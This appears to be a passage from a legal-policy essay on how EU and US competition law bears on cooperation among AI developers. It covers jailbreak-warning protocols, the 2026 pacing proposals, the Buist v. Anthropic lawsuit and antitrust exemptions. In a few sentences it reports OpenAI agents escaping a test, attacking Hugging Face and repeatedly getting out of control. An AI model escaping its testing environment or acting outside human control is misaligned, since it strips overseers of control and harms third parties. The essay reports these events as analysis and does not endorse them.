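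Flaws also turned out to be easier to find than to fix. When Anthropic launched a wider security programme on 8 October, it admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). Giving more companies access in April might therefore have produced many more reports of flaws than fixes.

### Hua and Belfield's fourteen forms of cooperation

Hua and Belfield reviewed fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies under EU competition law. Two are meant for the distant future. Under the Assist Clause in OpenAI's charter, the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to building human-level AI and start helping it. Under a Windfall Clause, a company would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The other twelve are ways to build trust sooner, and Hua and Belfield discuss them as agreements between competitors, information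 exchange and standard-setting.

The Forum's warnings are a form of information exchange, and its common thresholds are close to standard-setting. Glasswing is harder to classify, because its partners exchange information but Anthropic's decision to supply some companies and not others is mostly a supplier's choice. Hua and Belfield concentrate on Article 101 but warn that companies must also check other rules, such as the ban on abusing a dominant position. In the *Bronner* case of 1998, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company generally has to share something only if competitors cannot do without it. In February 2025 the Court relaxed this requirement for platforms that their owners have already opened to other companies, but it accepted that a threat to a platform's security can justify a refusal. Anthropic has strong competitors, so it may not be dominant.

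Hua and Belfield suggest that companies can reduce the risk under Article 101 by designing their cooperation to fall outside the prohibition or by showing that its benefits meet the conditions for an exemption. The first approach is much safer for an exchange of warnings, and it means removing competitively sensitive information from the warnings.

This has become more important since the review appeared in 2021. In July 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Portuguese banks that had told each other their planned loan terms. It held that an exchange of information can be a restriction by object even without a wider cartel, so companies can break the law just by telling each other what they intend to do.

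Hua and Belfield also say that AI companies compete on responsible development. If that is right, a developer's plans for its own safety measures can be competitively sensitive too. Developers can share a repair, but they shouldn't tell each other that they will do nothing beyond it, as the German carmakers effectively did with AdBlue.

### A protocol for warning rivals about a flaw

Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that makes its unreleased model give detailed help with a weapon in 46 of 50 attempts. The jailbreak exploits a common way of training safeguards, so competitors' models probably have the same flaw. The developer's security engineers write a warning, and an antitrust lawyer checks it against a list like this one.

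| Subject | Send | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | The prompts that reproduce it and how often they worked | The unreleased model's name, size and other abilities |
| The repair | The filter or training data that worked, and how many harmless requests it blocks | Training methods that recipients don't need for the repair |
| Attackers | Signs in usage logs that someone is trying the jailbreak | Names of ordinary customers, and any proposal to ban a customer jointly |
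| Timing | How long recipients should keep the flaw secret | The date of any launch |

The developer sends the warning to the Forum's staff, who forward it to one named security engineer at each member company. The board members shouldn't receive it, because several of them work on policy or public affairs and don't need to know how to reproduce a jailbreak. The developer should send the same warning directly to a government body, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and to competitors outside the Forum, whose models may be just as dangerous. If someone has already used the jailbreak to cause serious harm, the developer may also have to file a separate incident report.

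Recipients tell the Forum's staff when they have repaired their models. The staff tell the developer only when everyone has finished or 30 days have passed, whichever comes first. If the developer learned that one competitor had needed 25 days, it might guess that the competitor's next launch was in trouble.

The 30 days of secrecy are also a restriction, but a reasonable one. They prevent attackers from learning about the flaw before most developers have fixed it, and every company can keep selling and improving its models in the meantime.

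The launch date is different because nobody needs it to repair a model. Suppose the developer had planned to launch on 3 March and now expects to launch on 14 April. A competitor that plans to launch on 10 March would learn that it has five weeks before it must compete with the new model. It could charge more during those weeks, or postpone its own launch without losing many customers. If several competitors postponed their launches, customers would wait longer for better models even though nobody had proposed a delay.

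The developer may want to add that it has postponed its launch and hopes the others will do the same. Even if it sincerely thinks this is the responsible thing to say, it would be inviting its competitors to hold back, as Valassis did when it offered to end a price war. It can still postpone its own launch and tell its customers. If it believes nobody should launch until the flaw is repaired, it should take the evidence to an authority that can order a delay, such as the EU's AI Office.

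## The 2026 pacing proposals and the lawsuit Buist v. Anthropic

During the summer of 2026, frontier developers began to say openly that AI was advancing too fast and that they would like to slow down together. On 18 September, four of their customers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, which raises the question of whether competitors can form an illegal agreement through essays and social media posts.

### From the July letter to the September lawsuit

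Anthropic had already raised the idea in June, in an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so too, in a way it could verify. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, Scripps News reported. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

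On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that preventing risks now required slowing the improvement of AI models, though progress would "still seem fast". He was worried that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He also cited the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by hundreds of OpenAI's agents that had escaped from a test. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the danger.

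Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

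The second step is the legally difficult one. Holland & Knight describe several forms it could take. Developers might agree on checkpoints, such as requiring a model that can break into software at a certain success rate to pass particular safety tests before further training. They might also limit the computing power used for training, the kinds of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and asked the government to mediate or to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

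His rivals replied the same day. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." The plaintiffs allege that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also replied in agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

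Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes this sequence as central to the case. The plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

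### Coordinated pausing, the design from 2023

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had worked out a more precise scheme called coordinated pausing three years earlier. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and the other developers are told. Those developers then pause work on similar models while somebody investigates the danger and finds a way to reduce it. Everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

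Suppose a developer's new model proves able to design a dangerous virus. Under the 2023 scheme, its rivals would stop developing models with similar abilities but could keep working on a better translation tool. The pause would end when the developers had working safeguards. A general limit on the rate of progress would apply even if no model had failed a test, and it would have no obvious end.

A definite trigger makes the scheme easier to defend as a safety measure, but it doesn't solve the antitrust problem. The developers would have to commit to pausing, notify each other, verify that everyone had stopped and act against any that hadn't. Felstead points out that these features make a pause effective but would also establish the existence and terms of an agreement between competitors. A vague pause is harder to challenge in court, but developers have little reason to trust it.

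### Did the public statements form an agreement?

The plaintiffs argue that the four companies agreed to slow down, that slower improvement restricts output, that subscribers receive less for their money as a result, and that no exemption protects the companies.

The plaintiffs allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

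A public agreement can be illegal, but under the 2007 *Twombly* decision, plaintiffs need facts that plausibly suggest the companies committed themselves to a common plan, not just similar conduct or opinions. The replies of 12 September are weak evidence of such a commitment. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Neither named a model to delay, a limit on training or a date. Altman's one specific promise was to admit outside evaluators, which doesn't by itself slow development.

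The plaintiffs also argue that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that he understood his proposal as coordination, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. Both have a more innocent reading. People usually ask for permission before they act, so Amodei's request suggests that the coordination he had in mind had not yet begun. Altman said only that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence", just after welcoming a federal framework of safety requirements, so he may have meant safety work that was already legal.

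Lehane's statement is harder to dismiss. By his account, three competitors had been talking privately for weeks before one of them publicly proposed a slowdown. Talks about how to contain escaped agents would be much like the Frontier Model Forum's work, but if the companies discussed how long each would delay its next model, the plaintiffs would hardly need the posts as evidence. The case against SpaceXAI looks weaker because Lehane didn't mention the company, so the plaintiffs have mainly Musk's three-word reply.

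A lawsuit by passengers against AirTran and Delta shows how a claim like this can develop. In October 2008 AirTran's chief executive told investors that the company was ready to charge for a first checked bag but hadn't done so because Delta, its main rival in Atlanta, didn't. Delta announced a fee about two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. The passengers argued that AirTran had made an offer and Delta had accepted it. A judge let the case go ahead in 2010. In 2017, after years of evidence gathering, he ruled for the airlines because the evidence was consistent with an independent decision by Delta. The AI developers could also spend years handing over emails before winning.

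Amodei was also writing partly for legislators, and asking the government for rules is protected as lobbying. Scripps News reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

### Is slower improvement a restriction of output?

If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, their best argument is probably their second, that rivals harm consumers when they agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". Holland & Knight think a court could treat a pacing agreement as an output restriction. American authorities took a similar view of the carmakers' smog agreement, as did European authorities of the agreement on AdBlue tanks. Showing that their models were still improving quickly wouldn't help the developers, because the comparison is with how quickly the models would have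 improved under competition.

The developers' best reply would be that the restraint is ancillary to joint safety work. Suppose two of them develop a ten-week test of whether a model will try to escape from its testing environment, and each promises to leave its model unchanged until the results are in. The promise delays both models, but it is part of the test because the results would otherwise describe versions that no longer existed.

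This reply fails if the purpose of the agreement is to slow down. A promise to limit how much models improve each year doesn't make any test work better. Holland & Knight similarly thinks a court would view developers that jointly invest in safety research and set their own timelines very differently from developers that collectively slow down.

A developer could also argue that it is changing its output instead of reducing it. If it moves 100 engineers from making a coding assistant faster to making sure it doesn't delete customers' files, some customers will prefer the result. A developer can decide this for itself, but if all four agree to move the same share of their engineers, customers who would rather have the faster assistant will have no competitor to switch to.

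How much the agreement could restrict output also depends on which developers are outside it. Amodei's second step includes only developers in democratic countries. If Chinese developers kept improving their models, dissatisfied subscribers could switch to them, which would limit the harm to consumers. The slowdown would then also lose most of its safety benefit. Amodei wants to prevent China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown, partly by restricting its access to advanced chips. Governments would impose these restrictions, so asking for them is lawful, but the restrictions would also protect the developers that slowed down from outside competition. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust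 lawsuit*.

The developers' motives may matter less than critics suppose. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may gain from a slowdown that keeps everyone roughly where they are. But Stan notes that the plaintiffs don't claim the safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to. Sincere fear would not excuse an agreement among the companies to restrict output.

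### What subscribers may have lost

The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They argue that the slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions. Even if an agreement is illegal per se, private plaintiffs have to show that it injured them, and the harm from a delayed improvement is hard to measure.

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month. A better model, worth $6 a month more to her, would have arrived in January but arrives in April, so she loses $18. If the developer would have charged $4 a month more for the better model, she loses only $6. Ten million such subscribers would lose $60 million, which the court would triple to $180 million. But if the extra three months let the developer fix a fault that would have cost her $10, the delay leaves her better off.

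Each of these numbers describes something that did not happen, so a court would have to decide when the model would have appeared, what it would have cost and how well it would have worked. The plaintiffs would also have to separate delays caused by an agreement from delays a company chose for its own reasons. For example, OpenAI said in September that it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, after its agents repeatedly got out of control. It might have done that even if Amodei had never written his essay.

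The plaintiffs sued only six days after the essay, so they had little time to lose anything. This weakens their case for damages more than their case for an injunction, because a plaintiff can ask a court to prevent an injury that is only threatened. An order forbidding the four companies to coordinate their pace might matter more to the companies than damages, since it would also discourage lawful discussions that come close to prohibited coordination.

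The plaintiffs' last argument, that no exemption covers the companies, is largely correct. According to Stan, they argue that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency has ordered the companies to slow down. The White House Accord, which all four companies signed 11 days after the lawsuit, doesn't change this because it is voluntary. But a company needs an exemption only for conduct that would otherwise be illegal, so the lack of one doesn't help the plaintiffs prove that there was an agreement.

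### The engineers who refused to compete on price

The main obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the society lost in 1978. Its code of ethics prohibited members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, and that people would die when their structures failed.

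The trial court never decided whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that the trial court didn't need to. The Supreme Court called the defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", since only Congress can exempt a trade from competition. The *Buist* plaintiffs similarly argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

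The Court considered public safety explicitly. It noted that an almost endless number of products, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts, can cause serious harm if they are badly made, and concluded that exceptions for dangerous goods would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the case does not cover pacing because frontier AI is different in kind, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But a bridge collapse can also kill people who had no dealings with the engineer. AI might be far more dangerous than a bridge, but that is a difference of degree, and the opinion gives no level of danger at which the rule stops applying.

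The Court also rejected a public-interest justification in 1990. Lawyers in Washington who defended poor people accused of crimes had refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees, arguing that better pay would give their clients a better defence. The Court accepted that the cause might be worthwhile but still condemned the boycott under the per se rule. Holland & Knight cite this case and conclude that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court regards as a naked restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to limit competition.

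The engineers' case still leaves room for some agreements between developers. The Court said that professional rules may be lawful if they regulate and promote competition, for instance by preventing deceptive bids. By analogy, developers could agree to publish the results of a common safety test in a form that customers can compare, because developers would then be competing on safety as well as speed.

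A 1999 Supreme Court case about a dental association's restrictions on advertising discounts and quality supports a more ambitious argument. The Court thought the restrictions might improve competition because patients find it hard to check such claims, and it sent the case back for a fuller analysis. AI developers could similarly argue that customers can't tell a tested model from an untested one, so competition rewards speed at the expense of a quality customers would pay for. This argument is about how well the market works, so a court wouldn't have to weigh competition against safety. It supports a rule about what developers must test or disclose much better than a rule about their pace, because the dental association's restrictions didn't limit how many patients dentists could treat.

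Lower courts have occasionally gone further. When chiropractors sued the American Medical Association for telling doctors not to work with them, a federal appeals court allowed the association to argue that it was protecting patients. The association had to show that its concern for patients was genuine and reasonable, that this concern was its main motive, and that nothing less restrictive would have been enough. It lost, partly because it could have tried to inform the public instead of organising a boycott. AI developers would face the same problem if they could have published warnings, improved their safeguards separately or asked for a law.

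### Does the market already reward safety?

The *Buist* plaintiffs argue that companies can be responsible while competing, and that the alleged agreement is a "shortcut" that replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is not a defendant, has similarly claimed that the market already rewards safety.

Amodei's experience partly supports this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, combined proposals for legislation with an account of what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. He wrote that Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. If the best engineers prefer to work for careful companies, developers have a reason to be careful even when customers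 don't notice.

This has limits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate and objects that by racing towards superintelligence, the company encourages others to do the same. Recruitment also rewards practices that job candidates can see and like. It might lead a company to hire more safety researchers, but it is less likely to lead one to give up half a year of sales. The signatories of the July statement worked at these companies and still felt that competition prevented any one company from slowing down.

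### Texas v. BlackRock

A lawsuit about coal shows that courts may take shared public commitments seriously as evidence of an agreement. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the world's largest asset managers, which owned large stakes in competing American coal companies. The asset managers had joined groups whose members promised to work towards lower carbon emissions. The states claimed that the asset managers then used their shares to press the coal companies to produce less, which raised coal prices and the asset managers' profits.

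The asset managers denied this, saying they held the shares for their clients and had only encouraged companies to plan for climate risks. Vanguard had left one of the groups in 2022. The US antitrust agencies supported the states in 2025, arguing that reducing carbon emissions was not a defence for the asset managers, just as it would not be for airlines that fixed prices and therefore flew less. That August a federal judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead.

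The AI developers face a similar theory. In both cases, the plaintiffs treat a public promise to serve a good cause as part of an agreement to supply less, and the defendants can answer that they share an opinion but decided separately how to act on it. The *Buist* plaintiffs have one advantage because they accuse competing producers directly. Asset managers don't mine coal, so the states had to explain how minority shareholders could control coal companies' output.

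In other respects the states had a stronger case. Besides the commitments, they could cite shareholder votes and meetings with coal companies, and they could measure coal output and prices. The *Buist* plaintiffs sued before there was much conduct to describe, and nobody publishes a monthly figure for AI progress. The Texas judge decided only whether the states' allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling doesn't show that the asset managers broke the law.

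### The pacing proposals in order of legal risk

The proposals differ in how much each developer has to rely on the others, and the legal risk rises with it.

| Proposal | What a developer promises its rivals | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down alone | Nothing | No agreement, so no violation |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing, if each developer hires its own | Low risk, as long as evaluators don't pass on business plans |
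| Shared test thresholds | To meet certain requirements before continuing | Probably the rule of reason |
| Caps on training compute | To use less of an essential input | Considerable risk of the per se rule |
| A common pause | To stop developing or releasing some models | Highest risk of the per se rule |

A developer that slows down alone should be able to show its own reasons, especially if its rivals slow down in the same month. A record of failed safety tests would be better evidence of those reasons than an essay. The developer should also avoid making its decision depend on what others do. Anthropic's conditional statement in June carries some of the same risk as Valassis's public offer to a rival, though Anthropic proposed no definite terms.

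Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. Holland & Knight note that embedding evaluators doesn't require competitors to coordinate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and one of the organisations Amodei has in mind, could put a separate team in each company and prohibit the teams from discussing launch plans with each other.

Amodei expects voluntary standard-setting to work better once evaluators can verify what each company does. The evaluators could also detect cheating on a cap almost at once, which would make a cap easier to enforce. A court might see nothing wrong with the evaluators in 2026 but object if the companies later asked them to enforce a cap.

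The collusion risk from shared thresholds depends heavily on the details. If developers agree that a model able to hack into most company networks must pass two safety tests, one developer may pass in a week and another in six months, and they will still compete to be first. The risk grows if they agree to wait until the slowest developer passes.

Caps on training compute look technical, but they limit an input that developers need to improve their models. To see how much they would delay progress, suppose that developers increase their training compute by a factor of g each year, and that better methods make each unit of compute h times as useful. Effective compute then grows by a factor of gh a year. If a cap reduces g to k, reaching the level that developers would otherwise have reached in one year takes

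t = ln(gh) / ln(kh)

years. With g = 4, h = 3 and k = 2, t is about 1.39, so customers wait nearly 17 months for a model they would have had in 12. If AI systems begin to improve the methods themselves and h rises to 10, the same cap causes a delay of less than three months. This may be why the possible limits under Amodei's second step also include the use of AI to improve AI.

A cap is milder than a pause because developers would still compete to find better methods. They might argue that the per se rule therefore shouldn't apply. But if coal companies agreed to buy fewer excavators, they would also still compete to use them well, and a court would probably recognise the agreement as a way to dig less coal.

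A joint pause leaves the least competition. Felstead thinks Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason under current law to advise against one, even if the companies solved the verification problem. The lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and claims by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government decides not to. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that American competition specialists also fear a collective slowdown could be an illegal agreement. Felstead still doesn't want a general antitrust exemption for AI developers, because he thinks it could become cover for ordinary collusion.

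### The docket, and lawsuits that ask for a halt

The first dispute in *Buist* was about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and have a private arbitrator, rather than the court, decide the claims against it. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge refused to separate the company from the case. The ruling keeps the four companies together but doesn't indicate whether the judge thinks they made an agreement.

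Plaintiffs can win a procedural ruling and still lose their antitrust claim, as another case about ChatGPT shows. Users sued Microsoft for allegedly forcing OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California refused to send the claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That claim concerned a supplier and its customer, so the decision provides little guidance on how a court would treat an agreement between rivals.

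Meanwhile, other plaintiffs want the courts to stop or restrict AI development by the same companies. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that a group of non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued those companies on 12 November under California's laws against unfair business practices. They asked for an order blocking further development of the most advanced models and cited statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger. Florida had already asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued OpenAI, partly to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

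If a court ordered all five companies to slow down, they could obey without making an agreement with each other. A settlement would be riskier, because if the companies negotiated a common pace with the non-profits' lawyers, subscribers could argue that the companies had agreed on it among themselves. Each company would be safer if it settled separately, on terms that didn't depend on what the others accepted.

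## The request for an antitrust waiver and the legal protections that already exist

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in his September essay. Only Congress can grant a waiver, or exemption, because it is a statute that removes specified conduct from antitrust liability. An agency can promise not to sue, but that doesn't stop customers such as the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing.

American law already protects several kinds of cooperation between competitors. Most of these protections would help developers that build a safety test together, but not developers that agree to stop training models. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might cover both, because it lets the government start an agreement between competitors, supervise it and protect the companies that follow it.

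### What the developers asked for

Amodei requested a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But a footnote quoted in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" for pacing itself. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the request as a waiver to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. A waiver for conversations would protect developers while they argued about where to set a limit, but it might not protect them once they agreed on one, which is when customers would start to be harmed.

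By contrast, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with rivals and pointed to airlines as an industry in which competitors help each other on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The comparison works for sharing information about accidents but not for a pause, because airlines that agreed to fly fewer planes would be in antitrust trouble no matter how safe the remaining flights were.

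The request had apparently grown by October. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

### How officials and outside experts replied

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded to the essay three days later. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He objected to combining regulation with an exemption. A costly licence could keep newcomers out, and an exemption could then let the remaining companies stop competing.

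Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws were enough to deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said companies didn't need to coordinate to make safe products. He also said legitimate collaboration on safety needed no exemption because antitrust law didn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, also thought the existing rules could accommodate safety work. He said anyone at a frontier developer who had a concern "would get a meeting".

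These answers are more convincing about sharing warnings than about slowing down. Kanter is probably right that developers can tell each other about a jailbreak, but a joint pause is the sort of agreement that antitrust law prohibits. Officials may not want developers to have the option of pausing together.

Smaller competitors also objected. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a small group of "commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for AI while protected by an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar resistance from some members of Congress. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

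In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether developers that coordinate a slower rollout need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One preferred that the government regulate frontier models directly. Another warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". A third doubted that agencies could weigh safety against competition at all after the engineers' case of 1978, and wanted guidance because it is easier to withdraw than a statute. That helps if the guidance turns out to be bad, but a company planning a two-year research project may prefer something harder to withdraw.

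The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests requiring developers that use an antitrust safe harbour to publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. Customers would get more competition among slightly older models in return for less competition at the frontier. But published weights can't be recalled, so the evaluations would have to be reliable.

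The best argument for new legislation is that companies' lawyers stop useful work that a court would allow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors gave input on a bill now before Congress, cites Meserole's testimony that the Frontier Model Forum's members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and hadn't discussed how to counter it. Companies that want an exemption have an incentive to exaggerate such fears, but the risk of triple damages gives their lawyers a real reason to be careful.

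Just Security also gives a harder example. A recent executive order asks developers to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Several developers might be willing to allow 90 days, but each could lose customers by waiting alone. Agreeing on 90 days would help the government examine the models, but it would also be an agreement to delay their products.

### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

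Congress has acted before to counter excessive caution among lawyers. In 1984 it passed a law to encourage joint research, which it later extended to joint production and renamed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA). Under this law, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, even if its members compete. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the law's definition of a joint venture is broad enough to include well-drafted safety collaborations, since it covers theoretical analysis, experiments, testing and the exchange of research information.

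The members can also limit their damages to what the plaintiffs actually lost. To qualify, they must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, naming the members and describing the project. If a court found that a joint venture cost subscribers $60 million, the members would ordinarily owe $180 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from one of them. After a valid notification, they would owe $60 million plus the plaintiffs' legal costs. A court could still find them liable and order them to stop.

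The protection suits a project with a contract and a defined purpose, such as a joint laboratory for testing whether models try to escape. It is poorly suited to informal cooperation, such as an engineer calling a competitor the day after finding a flaw. According to Just Security, notification will generally be unavailable in such cases because no formal agreement exists for the companies to report.

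The NCRPA also doesn't cover an agreement to pause. It excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead points out, and most promises that limit a member's research outside the venture. Developers might still defend a short freeze during a joint test as an ancillary restraint, but they couldn't rely on the statute to limit the damages they owe.

### The 2004 law for standards bodies

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended the same two benefits, the rule of reason and single damages, to organisations that develop voluntary consensus standards. The organisation must notify the agencies and use a consensus process with the five required attributes. The law doesn't protect an organisation that fixes prices or divides up markets.

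The law protects the organisation but not the companies that take part. Congress excluded participants from its definition of a standards development organisation and left their liability unchanged when they stand to benefit from the standard. If this law had been in force when ASME sent its boiler letter, ASME might have owed only single damages, but McDonnell & Miller would still have faced triple damages.

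Suppose a qualifying body publishes a test for hacking ability and says that a model scoring above 50% is dangerous. The body gets the law's protection for developing the test. If four developers then promise each other to stop training whenever one of their models exceeds 50%, the body's notification doesn't protect them, because they made the promise themselves.

### Business review letters and the 2014 cybersecurity statement

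Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they carry out a plan, as the GSMA did for its new procedures. They have to describe the plan accurately, and the department can still sue later if the plan has anticompetitive effects. The FTC's advisory opinions work in a similar way.

Just Security notes that these procedures often take months, but they can be faster. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer urgent questions about the coronavirus within seven days of receiving the necessary information. On 4 April the department told five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, that it didn't intend to challenge their joint work with the government to find and deliver protective equipment. The department could promise seven-day answers on AI safety without waiting for Congress.

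A letter doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. A court may find the department's reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. Woodward's offer of a meeting would provide even less protection, because it would produce no published opinion for a judge to read.

The agencies took a broader approach to cybersecurity. On 10 April 2014 they issued a joint policy statement because lawyers had advised some companies not to share information about attacks with competitors. The statement explained that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing. It covered technical facts, such as the signature of a malicious program or a way to block the program, which reveal little about a company's prices or plans. Mondaq considers the statement a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, but not necessarily for agreements about release dates or the pace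 of development.

Companies remained uncertain, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). It exempts companies from antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other deal with a threat. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers some AI safety research, but he would prefer that Congress say so explicitly. A jailbreak that attackers use to write malicious software is reasonably close to a cyber threat, unlike a test result showing that a model can help design a biological virus.

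CISA 2015 is also temporary. Its authorities run only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend them through 2035. In November, 35 business associations, including the Chamber of Commerce, urged Congress to keep the extension.

### The collaboration guidelines and their withdrawal

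Until 2024, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the FTC and the Justice Department published in April 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies analysed joint projects and described two "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not challenge a project. The first covered projects whose members together had no more than 20% of each affected market. The second covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it.

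Suppose six companies can develop frontier models. Two of them could have worked together in the research zone, because four would have remained outside. If four had worked together, only two would have remained, and the agencies would have examined the project in detail. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se, so neither would have protected a naked pause.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect later developments in the law. Khan and Kanter, who now say the law is clear enough, led the two agencies when the guidelines explaining it were withdrawn. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. According to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, he later said it was done "out of spite and resentment" and had left businesses in the dark.

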